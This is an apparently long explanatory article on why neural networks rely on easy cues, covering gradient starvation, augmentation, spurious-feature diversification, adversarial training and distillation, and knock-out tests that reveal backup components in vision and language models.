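Shah and colleagues gave the hard cue a much larger head start than a random seed could provide. They trained a network on seven-band cues alone until it classified perfectly, then added the easy one-threshold cue and continued training. The network began to use the easy cue as well. When they instead started from a halfway mixture of the trained weights and random ones, the network came to rely on the easy cue alone.

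They also proved a theorem about a simplified version of the data. The label $y$ is $-1$ or $1$, and the easy cue equals $y$. The harder cue is 0 in one class and, in the other, $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability. Early in training, every example pushes a unit's weight on the easy cue in the same direction, but the pushes on its weight for the harder cue almost cancel. For nearly every choice of starting weights, the weight on the easy cue becomes larger than the weight on the harder one by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the input. The network in this theorem uses ordinary ReLUs, so an easy cue can gain the larger weight without the smoothed activation function that Allen-Zhu and Li's proof depends on.

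Neither averaging such networks nor distilling them should add the photograph, because none of them has learned it.

The joined images are an extreme case, however. Every image contains both halves, so a network that uses only the digit makes no mistakes during training. Some ordinary photographs of cars don't show the wheels, and these push the network at least slightly towards learning headlights.

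### Gradient starvation

In the theorem, the network comes to rely on the easy cue while every training example still contributes fully to the gradient. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki and colleagues explain why the network does not make up for this by learning the harder cue later. Like Allen-Zhu and Li, they argue that examples have less influence on training once the network classifies them confidently. The term "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

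A linear classifier with two perfect cues illustrates the effect. Let the cues have strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ and weights $a_1$ and $a_2$, which start at zero. If both cues favour the correct class in every example, the score for that class is $m = a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2$, and gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da_1}{dt} = s_1(1-\hat{y}), \qquad \frac{da_2}{dt} = s_2(1-\hat{y}),$$

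where $\hat{y}$ is the probability of the correct class. The weights stay in the proportion $s_1 : s_2$, so the second cue's share of the score is

$$\frac{a_2 s_2}{m} = \frac{s_2^2}{s_1^2 + s_2^2}.$$

Suppose the digit is ten times as strong as the photograph, so the photograph contributes 1/101 of the score. When the classifier reaches a probability of 99%, the score is about 4.6, and the photograph's share is only 0.05. The photograph alone would then give the correct class a probability of 51%. If the digit had been absent, training on the photograph would eventually have reached 99% too.

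Pezeshki and colleagues prove a similar result for networks in the neural tangent kernel approximation, whose features stay fixed during training. Let $z_2^*$ be the network's response to the weaker of two cues at the end of training. If the cues interact during training, then

$$\frac{dz_2^*}{ds_1^2} < 0,$$

so strengthening the dominant cue reduces what the network learns about the other. The damage is greatest when the strengths are very different. In a very wide network, these strengths depend on the data and the architecture but hardly on the seed, so starvation should favour the same cue in every run.

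A small change in the data can be enough to make a network ignore a cue. In a two-dimensional example from Pezeshki and colleagues, a network with 500 hidden units used both dimensions to separate two curved groups of points. When they moved the groups slightly apart, just enough for a straight line to separate them, a network trained on the new points ignored one of the dimensions.

Their remedy penalises large scores instead of large weights, which keeps the network from becoming so confident that the gradient disappears. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on greyscale images. The network still learned the colours, but it made less confident predictions from them and also learned the digits' shapes.

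This supports starvation as the mechanism, although the researchers needed the test images to choose the strength of the penalty. Colour was also an imperfect cue, whereas both cues in the linear example are always right, and penalising the score there would leave their shares unchanged. Yunis likewise notes that the method needs data in which no single easy cue predicts the label perfectly.

Simplicity bias can also be useful, because it makes a network less likely to fit weak cues that happen to match its training images. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias in CLIP models, which learn from images and their captions. After further training on specific tasks, models with a stronger bias did better on images unlike the training data but were less able to withstand direct adversarial attacks.

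### Making a network learn the photograph

*Evading the Simplicity Bias* also trained sets of models to differ from one another, and these sets learned predictive signals from all four blocks of the paper's images. In a 2026 thesis, Yunis got a similar result on the MNIST-CIFAR images by changing which weights a network could learn.

The method, a form of projected gradient descent, relies on the singular value decomposition. This decomposition writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each responding to one direction in the layer's input, and ranks them by strength. Yunis assumes that the strongest parts contain the most important features. Training then proceeds in rounds:

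1. Train a network normally until it converges.
2. Find the three strongest input directions in each layer except the last, and add them to a list.
3. Start again from new random weights. At every step, remove the components of the weights and gradients that lie along the listed directions.
4. Repeat the second and third steps, for up to 50 rounds in total.

If the rows of $\tilde{V}^{\top}$ are the listed directions, the third step replaces the gradient $\nabla W$ with

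$$\nabla W\,(I - \tilde{V}\tilde{V}^{\top}).$$

Yunis tested which half of the image each network used by replacing either the digit or the photograph with one from the other class and keeping the original label. In early rounds, replacing the digit caused errors in almost 100% of the images, and replacing the photograph had no effect. In late rounds, replacing the digit caused errors in fewer than half of the images, while replacing the photograph caused errors in more than 60%. The first layer initially detected digits, then finer and finer details of the digits, and only later responded much to the photographs.

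A small four-layer network can therefore learn to use the photograph if its training blocks enough of the digit. But the late networks did worse on ordinary test images, so they had partly replaced one cue with the other. They also provided only slightly more information about the photographs. A linear classifier that used the middle layers of five late networks distinguished cars from trucks with 69.3% accuracy (standard deviation 3.9 points), compared with 65.1% for five early ones.

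On a harder task, the method did little better than changing the random seed. Yunis trained ensembles of ResNet-18s on ten ImageNet classes, then reused their features to classify CIFAR-100. The ensemble trained in successive rounds scored 30.4%, while an ensemble of ordinary networks with different seeds scored 29.8%. The successive networks may have learned the same features in different directions, because the projection does not prevent this. Penalising similarity between the networks' internal responses raised accuracy to 35.7%. The ordinary networks had therefore missed useful features, even with different seeds.

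Yunis found no comparable gain in language models, using ensembles of six trained on children's stories and tested on Simple English Wikipedia. Ordinary ensembles had a loss of 7.68. Several methods of making the members differ, including penalties for similar predictions and extra training on tokens that earlier members predicted poorly, gave losses between 7.65 and 7.72, which was not a significant improvement.

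When Yunis penalised similar internal responses, the language models' responses became less alike, but the gradients of their prediction loss stayed similar. The models had apparently reduced the penalty without learning to predict differently, so the result doesn't show that models trained from different random seeds had already found all the useful cues. The test was also severe, since a loss of 7.68 means the models typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 2,200.

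### How the amount of data changes the preferred cue

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that a network's choice of cue depends on the amount of training data. They compare learning to sending someone the labels of $N$ images in as few bits as possible. The sender first transmits a rule for predicting the labels, then whatever information the rule leaves out. The total length is

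$$J = L + N\ell,$$

where $L$ is the length of the rule and $\ell$ is the average number of additional bits per label. An easy cue has a short rule, but a harder cue may predict the labels better and so save bits on every image. The harder cue gives the shorter message once

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{easy}}}{\ell_{\text{easy}} - \ell_{\text{hard}}}.$$

For example, if its rule is 2,000 bits longer but saves half a bit per label, the switch should come at 4,000 images.

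To estimate $L$, Marty and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data in which only one cue was informative. They added up the excess loss on new examples until the network had converged. A rule is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from few examples.

One test of the argument used images of digits, and the task was to decide whether the digit was at least 5. In one setting, the digit's shape always gave the right answer, while its colour did so in 75% of the images. Networks trained on little data used colour, and networks trained on more data used shape.

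In another setting, shape predicted the label correctly in 85% of the images. A strip of pixels at the edge showed how to interpret the colour, and the strip and colour together always gave the correct label. But a network had to memorise 100 patterns to use the strip. Networks switched from shape to this combination as the training set grew, so more data made them depend on a cue that might not exist in other images. Increasing the number of patterns delayed the switch, as predicted. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

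This is strong evidence that the formula predicts the behaviour of small networks on these images. The formula explains less about why they behave this way, because the estimate of $L$ already comes from how quickly the same kind of network learns each cue.

For the MNIST-CIFAR images, the formula implies that more data would not make a network switch from the digit to the photograph, because if the digit is always right, the photograph cannot save any bits. The formula can also fit the synthetic experiment in which the easy cue was uninformative for 10% of examples. This cue leaves about 0.1 bits per label unexplained, or 4,000 bits for 40,000 examples. Networks should therefore keep using it if the rule for a seven-band cue is more than 4,000 bits longer than the rule for the easy cue, and they might switch if they had more data.

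The observed switches were gradual, although the theory predicts abrupt ones. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network near the switching point may use both cues. But they averaged three or ten runs with different seeds and training samples, so individual runs could instead have switched abruptly at different sizes. In that case, the seed could affect which cue a network uses near the switching point, even if one cue is much easier than the other.

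### When different seeds should learn different views

In one of the synthetic datasets built by Shah and colleagues, no cue is easier than the others. Each input has 50 numbers, which all follow a five-band pattern and are equally predictive. Networks with different starting weights relied on different numbers. The researchers kept the training set small, so a single network scored about 75%, and ensembles of five and ten improved on this by about 15% and 20%. Some of the gain came from averaging out overfitting, but the networks' reliance on different numbers is direct evidence that starting weights can determine which cues a network uses.

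Networks trained from different seeds should therefore learn different views when two conditions hold. First, a network must learn the views at nearly the same speed, so that chance differences early in training outweigh any difference in difficulty. Second, the view it learns first must be enough to classify most of the training images, so that little gradient remains for learning the others. A car's wheels and headlights might meet both conditions, but the MNIST-CIFAR images fail the first because the digits are much easier to learn than the photographs.

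## Training methods that make networks use more cues, and what this does for robustness

Training does little to teach a network to recognise headlights if wheels already identify nearly all the cars in the training images. Training methods can change this, for example by hiding the wheels in more of the images. How much the additional cue improves robustness depends on what goes wrong when the network is in use.

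When a cue is missing, as when a car faces the camera and its wheels are out of sight, a second cue should be enough to recognise the car. A cue can also mislead. A road usually indicates a car, but the image may show a cow standing on a road, and other cues can correct the mistake only if together they outweigh the road. An attacker may also make small changes to the pixels to make the network fail. Additional cues help against this only if the attacker can't disturb them all at once.

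### Hiding the view a network has learned

*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* extends the two-view model to training on altered images. Cropping a photograph may cut off a car's wheels, and CutOut, which covers a random square, may hide them. In the model, such an operation weakens one randomly chosen view of the correct class from a strength of at least 1 to a constant below 0.4. The constant is below 0.4 because views of other classes can be that strong. When the wheels are weakened, a network that recognises cars only by their wheels can no longer classify the image reliably.

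In the four-feature example, 10% of the cars show only headlights. If cropping removes a view from a quarter of the multi-view images, another 10% of the cars lose their wheels, which doubles the number that the network can recognise only by their headlights. Training programs usually choose a new crop each time they use a photograph, so over many passes most cars will appear without wheels at some point. This should make it harder for the network to memorise these cars as exceptions instead of learning headlights. The gradient for headlights therefore stays large until the network has learned them.

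The paper's first theorem concerns the total alignment $A_{i,\ell}$ of a class's units with each of its two views. After training with view removal, with high probability,

$$A_{i,1},\, A_{i,2} \geq \Omega(\log k),$$

whereas ordinary training leaves one of the two below $1/\mathrm{polylog}(k)$. A network trained with view removal therefore classifies nearly all single-view test examples correctly, instead of about half. The augmentation has to remove a view from just $1/\mathrm{polylog}(k)$ of the images, which is still far more than the $1/\mathrm{poly}(k)$ that were single-view to begin with. The proof also assumes that a crop seldom removes both views, since they lie in different parts of the image.

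Mixing images makes a network learn more cues only if it hides part of an image. Mixup blends two complete images into $\lambda x + (1-\lambda)x'$ and blends their labels in the same proportion. Wheels and headlights both become fainter but stay visible, so the network can keep relying on wheels. The paper proves that Mixup strengthens the network's response to what it learns, which helps with noisy images, but leaves accuracy on clean single-view examples at about half. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. The rectangle can cover the wheels, so in the theory a network trained with CutMix learns both views.

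The experiments measured accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-100 test images:

| Training images | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 63.69% | 73.75% |
| Colours changed | 64.20% | 74.34% |
| CutOut | 66.86% | 77.60% |
| Random cropping | 69.27% | 77.83% |
| Mixup | 67.41% | 75.55% |
| CutMix | 71.53% | 79.24% |
| Random cropping and Mixup | 71.39% | 79.59% |

The ranking of the methods partly fits the theory, because those that both hide parts of images and mix images do best. But Mixup raises VGG-16's accuracy by 3.7 points, slightly more than CutOut does, although in the theory only CutOut adds a view. Higher accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned more views. Testing the networks on cars with hidden wheels would check this more directly.

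The theorem suggests why single networks in earlier sections seemed to use several parts of an object. Standard training on ImageNet includes random cropping, which may have led a network such as InceptionV1 to learn both windows and wheels. In that case, its detectors would count against the single-network claim only if it had been trained without such alterations.

### Outvoting a misleading cue

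Hiding parts of an image does not teach a network which cues will remain reliable elsewhere. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that using many different spurious cues can be better than using a few.

In their example, two networks distinguish dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but the first also uses the background and the second also uses the fur. In the training images, cows stand on grass and camels have brown fur. The test image shows a dog with brown fur on grass:

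| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network using shape and background | 0.4 | **0.6** | 0 |
| Network using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | **0.6** |
| Average | **0.4** | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each network is wrong, but their average is right. They agree about the shape, while their spurious cues point to different wrong classes.

Lin and colleagues also analyse a case in which each network knows two stable cues, which always indicate the correct class, and three spurious ones. The two networks have no cues in common. In the new setting, each spurious cue becomes random with probability $p$ and then indicates any of the three classes with equal probability. A single network can fail when none of its spurious cues indicates the correct class. The average of the two networks fails only if at least four of the six indicate the same wrong class, and its error rate is

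$$\frac{2p^5}{81} + \frac{17p^6}{729}.$$

Lin and colleagues give a single network's error rate as $p^3/9$, but this seems to count only ties and omit cases where all three spurious cues agree on a wrong class. Including those cases gives $5p^3/27$, which is 13.5% when $p = 0.9$, compared with 2.7% for the average.

They tested the idea on images of digits with 32 coloured patches. In the training images, the colour of every patch identified the digit. In the test images, each patch had probability $p$ of losing this connection. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights gave these results:

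| $p$ | First network | Second network | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.05% | 71.77% | 78.64% |
| 0.8 | 48.57% | 49.26% | 55.25% |
| 0.9 | 26.01% | 26.63% | 29.28% |

Each network had learned only some of the patches, and the ensemble used a more diverse set. When there was only one patch, both networks learned it and averaging helped little. This is good evidence that a single network learns only some of the available cues and that the random seed affects which ones, but the conditions were favourable because the patches were all about equally easy to learn. Each patch also counted as a view within the training data, where it was sufficient to identify the class, but such a cue can still fail on other data.

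Lin and colleagues tested a CLIP model and a copy trained further on ImageNet, both on photographs. The original's accuracy averaged 58.1% over five sets of unusual test images and the copy's 53.8%, but a model with the average of their weights reached 63.0%. It correctly classified many images that both had got wrong. These corrections fit the dog example, although random errors in two sets of scores can cancel and have the same effect.

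Averaging can also do harm. In one theory, adding a network with no stable cues can make a good network worse, and an overconfident network can dominate the combined prediction. The further-trained CLIP model was right about only 37% of the images in one test set, but its average confidence there was above 70%. Training this model in ways that reduce overconfidence raised the averaged model's accuracy from 63.0% to 64.9%. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) finds that making models differ is not enough for good performance in new settings, because the training method must also favour suitable cues.

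### Removing one spurious cue can expose another

If several spurious cues compete to determine a network's prediction, removing one may give another more influence. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

They pasted photographs of cars onto urban or rural backgrounds and added an object beside each car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The task was to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In the training images, the background matched the type of car 95% of the time, and so did the object. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost when these cues misled it:

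| Training method | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO with background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO with object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| CutMix | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO gives more weight to the groups of training images on which the network does worst. When the images were grouped only by background, the network did better on images with misleading backgrounds but worse on those with misleading objects, and grouping by object labels had the reverse effect.

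Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a simplified model in which cues add up. Each cue adds its strength to the score if it indicates the correct class and subtracts it if it misleads. Suppose the car itself has a strength of 2, the background 3 and the object 1.5. The network is right if the total is positive:

| Cues in use | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
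|---|---|---|---|
| Car, background, object | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| Car, background | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Car, object | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Car | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Removing the object makes the network fail when only the background is misleading, because the object no longer helps to outweigh the background, which is as strong as before. The lowest total in each row still rises whenever training removes another spurious cue, and Alavi proves that worst-case accuracy never falls in this model. Removing only the background would make the network get every case right.

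Alavi found the same pattern in images of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water, where the background and a watermark were both spurious cues. Training that made the background uninformative lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. But it raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%, and making the watermark uninformative as well raised it to 98.2%.

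The CutMix results need a different explanation, because CutMix made the network worse even when both cues misled it, which removing a spurious cue cannot do in Alavi's model. The network must have come to rely more on the background or less on the car. One likely reason is that a pasted rectangle can cover the car or the object but seldom the whole background, so the background becomes the most dependable cue during training. CutMix can therefore increase a network's reliance on the background, even though it is meant to teach the network more views of a car.

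Lin's and Li's findings are compatible, since in both cases one spurious cue can help correct another. Diversity works well when there are many spurious cues that fail independently. With only two strong ones, both can easily fail together, and when they did, networks given ordinary training lost 69 percentage points of accuracy.

Li and colleagues got their best results by training a separate final layer for each kind of alteration, such as swapped backgrounds or objects. Another classifier estimated which alteration an image most resembled and weighted the layers accordingly. But they had to know beforehand which kinds of spurious cue to alter. They also found that ImageNet networks associate a Chinese watermark with cartons. Adding a similar watermark to every test image reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*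 (2024) points out that a network that passes tests for known spurious cues may still depend on unknown ones.

### Why adversarial training can neglect a view

An attacker does not have to wait for a misleading background. Adversarial training prepares a network by attacking it at every step:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right].$$

For each image $x$ with label $y$, adversarial training searches a set $S$ of small changes for the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss $L$. It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the altered image. The resulting networks resist attacks much better but usually classify unaltered images less accurately.

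*Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* attributes part of this loss to single-view images. In its version of the four-feature example, suppose a network has learned to detect wheels and begins to learn headlights. In ordinary training this only helps, because the network can now classify cars whose wheels aren't visible. But a new headlight detector is easy to disturb, so in adversarial training it gives the attacker another feature to attack in the 60% of images that show both parts.

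The paper illustrates this with a calculation. Each view the network detects adds 1 to the score of the correct class. An attack on the network adds 0.9 to the score of a wrong class through the wheel detector, but 2.4 through the new headlight detector. The table gives the probability of the correct class under attack. Its last column is for a headlight detector that is as resistant to attack as the wheel detector.

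| Image shows | Wheels only learned | Fragile headlight detector added | Sturdy headlight detector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (60%) | 52% | 21% | 55% |
| Only wheels (20%) | 52% | 52% | 52% |
| Only headlights (20%) | 0% | 20% | 52% |
| Average | 42% | 27% | 54% |

The network would do best with two robust detectors, but gradient descent may never reach that state because the second detector at first makes the network easier to attack.

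The numbers are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out memorisation. This omission is important because in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, memorising the leftover images lets an ordinary network stop after learning one view. The paper instead assumes that ordinary training usually learns both views, so it depends on the data claim but contradicts the single-network claim for ordinary training.

If ordinary training does learn more views, it should be able to help adversarial training. The paper's method, CKTAT, works as follows:

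1. Train a network $T$ on unaltered images.
2. Give a second network $S$ the same weights, so that it does not have to learn the views again.
3. For each image $x$, find a small change that misleads $S$, producing $x'$.
4. Train $S$ to reduce

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T^{\tau}(x),\, S(x')\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x),\, S(x')\big).$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term trains $S$ to match $T$'s soft labels, with a temperature $\tau$, even though $S$ receives the altered image. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, penalises $S$ for changing its prediction under attack.

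These are the results for 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. PGD is an attack that takes repeated gradient steps, and AutoAttack combines several stronger ones.

| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.92% | 51.71% | 43.77% |
| TRADES | 82.40% | 53.84% | 48.72% |
| HAT | 82.54% | 56.02% | 50.10% |
| CKTAT, $\beta = 0$ | 86.54% | 54.23% | 50.01% |
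| CKTAT, $\beta = 6$ | 83.45% | 56.80% | 51.87% |

CKTAT improves robustness with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images, but the ordinary network's guidance explains only part of this result. Removing that network's soft labels lowers accuracy under PGD by 1.5 points, from 56.80% to 55.34%. Removing the second term, which has no particular connection to additional views, lowers it by 2.6 points.

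Using an ordinary network as the teacher can also reduce robustness. With five earlier methods, it raised accuracy under PGD attack for a large student but lowered accuracy for the smaller ResNet-18. The paper suggests that such a teacher is too hard for a small network to learn from.

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 ResNet-18s by six adversarial methods, using ten seeds for each, and found 5,217 training images that all 60 misclassified. For a much larger network, the number fell to 1,559. This suggests that networks of a given size cannot learn some cues robustly, whatever their seed. If the images were hard only because each seed had picked the wrong one of two similar views, some of the networks should have recognised them.

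Lee and Chung prove, in a model where the student cannot represent one of the cues, that a teacher's confident labels on images with that cue make the student memorise noise. An uncertain teacher avoids this. A teacher that has learned more views therefore helps only if the student can learn them too. The harm from confident labels may be why CKTAT benefits from a high temperature, which makes the teacher's labels less confident. Raising the temperature from 1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 53.40% to 56.81%.

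Soft labels may also help for a reason that has little to do with views. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found that networks at their most robust use more cues shared by several classes. As training continues and the networks overfit, they turn to cues specific to one class. Wheels would be a shared cue for cars and trucks, and so not a view of a car, but a soft label could still teach a network that the two classes resemble each other.

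### One small change can disturb every view

Redundancy helps in occlusion tests because covering the wheels, windows and headlights requires a separate patch for each. But an attacker can change every pixel slightly, and so can target all three cues at once.

According to earlier work reviewed in *Ignition Phase* (2025), networks are vulnerable to attack mainly because they rely on patterns that predict the class but can be altered by tiny changes. People often cannot see these patterns, but even a detector for something as visible as a wheel can have this weakness. In another theory by Allen-Zhu and Li, which the work on CKTAT builds on, each detector responds strongly to its own feature and very weakly to many others. Ordinary images contain few of these other features, so the weak responses hardly matter, but an attacker can add a little of all of them at once so that the weak responses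 add up.

Suppose a wheel detector has a weight of 1 for wheels and 0.01 for each of 10,000 other feature directions. An image that contains five of the other features at full strength changes the detector's response by 0.05. If an attacker changes the image by 0.005 in each of the 10,000 directions, the total change has a length of 0.5, half that of a wheel at full strength. The response changes by $10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.005 = 0.5$, ten times the change from the five features.

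A simplified calculation shows when more views help. Let each of $n$ views add 1 to a car's score, and let $g_i$ be the direction, of length 1, in which an attacker can most easily weaken view $i$. If responses are linear and every pair of directions has a dot product of $c$, the smallest change that brings the score to zero has the length

$$\frac{n}{\lVert g_1 + \cdots + g_n \rVert} = \frac{n}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}}.$$

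If the directions are orthogonal, this is $\sqrt{n}$, so with four views the attacker needs a change twice as large as with one. If they are identical, it is 1 and additional views give no protection. With $c = 0.25$, four views raise the required change by about 50%, and no number of views can more than double it. The protection from additional views therefore depends on whether the detectors share a weakness, which cannot be determined by counting the parts that a network can recognise.

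## Knock-out tests and explanations when a network has a backup

Researchers can remove a network's components, just as they hide parts of an image in occlusion studies. Either kind of knock-out test can mislead when something else in the image or the network does the same job.

### Three scores for the same wheels

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for "car" if it detects wheels or headlights, and 0 otherwise. In a photograph that shows both, hiding either one leaves the output at 1, so each cue scores 0 on a removal test. If the test instead starts with both hidden and reveals one cue, the output rises from 0 to 1 and that cue scores 1, whichever it is.

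Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, give a third answer. The method reveals the cues one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one adds. Wheels add 1 if they come first and 0 if headlights do, so each cue gets 1/2.

These scores answer different questions. As in the occlusion studies, removal tests whether the wheels are necessary, and showing them alone tests whether they are sufficient. The Shapley value is the wheels' fair share of the credit for the output. The table compares the scores for five possible classifiers:

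| What the output depends on | Fall when wheels are hidden | Rise when only wheels are shown | Shapley value of wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Headlights only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both together | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Half a point for each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two columns together distinguish all five classifiers, but no single column is enough to identify the "or" classifier. A classifier that ignores wheels would also have a removal score of 0, and one that uses only wheels would also score 1 for wheels alone. Three of the five have a Shapley value of 1/2.

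Another solution is to remove both cues at once. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, define the interaction between two parts as the effect of removing them together minus the effects of removing each separately. For wheels and headlights this is

$$I = \Delta_{\text{both}} - \Delta_{\text{wheels}} - \Delta_{\text{headlights}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the fall in the output. The interaction is 1 if either cue is enough, −1 if the classifier needs both, and 0 in the other three cases.

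Testing pairs of cues is not always enough. If the network can also recognise the class from the windows alone, hiding the wheels and headlights together still changes nothing, and every pair has an interaction of 0. Only hiding all three cues reveals the redundancy. With $n$ cues there are $2^n$ combinations to test, which soon becomes impractical.

### Removing the units for a ski resort

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed units from a VGG-16 that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They set the chosen units' outputs to zero and did not retrain the network. To measure the damage to one class, they tested how well the network told that class from all the others, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

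The last convolutional layer has 512 units. Bau and colleagues ranked them by how much removing each one impaired recognition of the class "ski resort". The top four detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units left in the layer | "Ski resort" against the rest | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
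| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network's ability to recognise ski resorts is therefore concentrated in about 4% of the layer. Other classes are similar. On average, removing a class's top 20 units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing all the other units in the layer lowered it by only 3.6 points.

An earlier study, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), also found that removing a unit can strongly affect single classes while barely changing overall accuracy. For example, removing a unit that responds to beds mainly affected recognition of bedrooms and hotel rooms.

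If the other 492 units had contained a full backup for "ski resort", accuracy would have stayed high after the top 20 were removed. But the experiment doesn't rule out redundancy among those 20. The snow and mountain units might each be enough in many photographs, or the network might need both. Comparing the drop in accuracy from removing each one alone with the drop from removing both would help to settle this.

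### Backup heads in a language model

The clearest examples of backups come from language models, where the redundancy is among the model's components rather than parts of an image. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, correctly completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They looked for a circuit, a small set of components that is responsible for most of this behaviour. The components were attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. GPT-2 small has 144 of them.

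Three heads, which Wang and colleagues called name movers, copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. To knock out a head, the researchers replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. They measured performance as the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", a difference that averaged 3.56 in the intact model.

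Knocking out all three name movers lowered this difference by only 5%. Other heads began to copy the name instead, and the researchers identified the eight most influential as backup name movers. Before the knock-out, four of these eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly followed the subject, "John".

Backups also make it harder to check an explanation. When the full circuit of 26 heads was run without the rest of the model, its score difference was 0.46 away from the model's. A simpler circuit without the backups was only 0.1 away, so a test of whether the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour would give no reason to include the backups.

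Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If $F$ is the average score difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit, then

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which is enough, and an explanation includes only the first. Removing the first circuit leaves the explanation with nothing, while the model still works. The 26-head circuit passed this test for randomly chosen sets and for whole groups of similar heads. But a search for the worst case found sets that produced a gap of up to 3.09, so the explanation was still missing something important.

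### Self-repair without a backup

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that require a fact, such as which sport a player is known for. For each layer, they measured how much it directly adds to the score of the model's top answer, and how much that score falls when they replace the layer's output with its output for other prompts. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less than the layer's direct contribution. A fall at least as large as that contribution would be expected, because damage to one layer can also disturb later ones.

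Part of the reason was that a later attention layer increased its own contribution. Also, some late layers that normally lower the top answer's score lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the loss.

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups come from dropout, which trains a network to work without some of its components. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause, at least in that model. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components.

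Removing a component can lower the score less than expected even when the network has no backup. Suppose one component adds 1 to the score of an answer, and a later component subtracts 70% of whatever the first one adds, leaving 0.3. Removing the first component lowers the score by only 0.3, because the later one no longer has anything to subtract. It looks as if a backup has replaced the missing 0.7, but no other component has started adding to the score.

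*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of self-repair to this kind of lost cancellation. Another part comes from normalisation, which can amplify the remaining components' contributions when removing a component reduces the network's total activity.

Backups and lost cancellation can also occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) took a model with 410 million parameters and removed, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. The backup heads contributed more, while heads that normally suppress copied words almost stopped doing so.

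### Finding the other half of an "or"

Gong and colleagues re-examined the name movers in GPT-2 small to test whether researchers can find backups systematically. Removing the three name movers reduced the score difference, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups reduced it by 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects, as expected for an "or".

They prove that measuring individual components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore remove each component twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main components, and record how much the model's output changes each time. The components whose effect grows most should be the backups. In the car example, hiding the headlights has no effect while the wheels are visible but an effect of 1 once the wheels are hidden.

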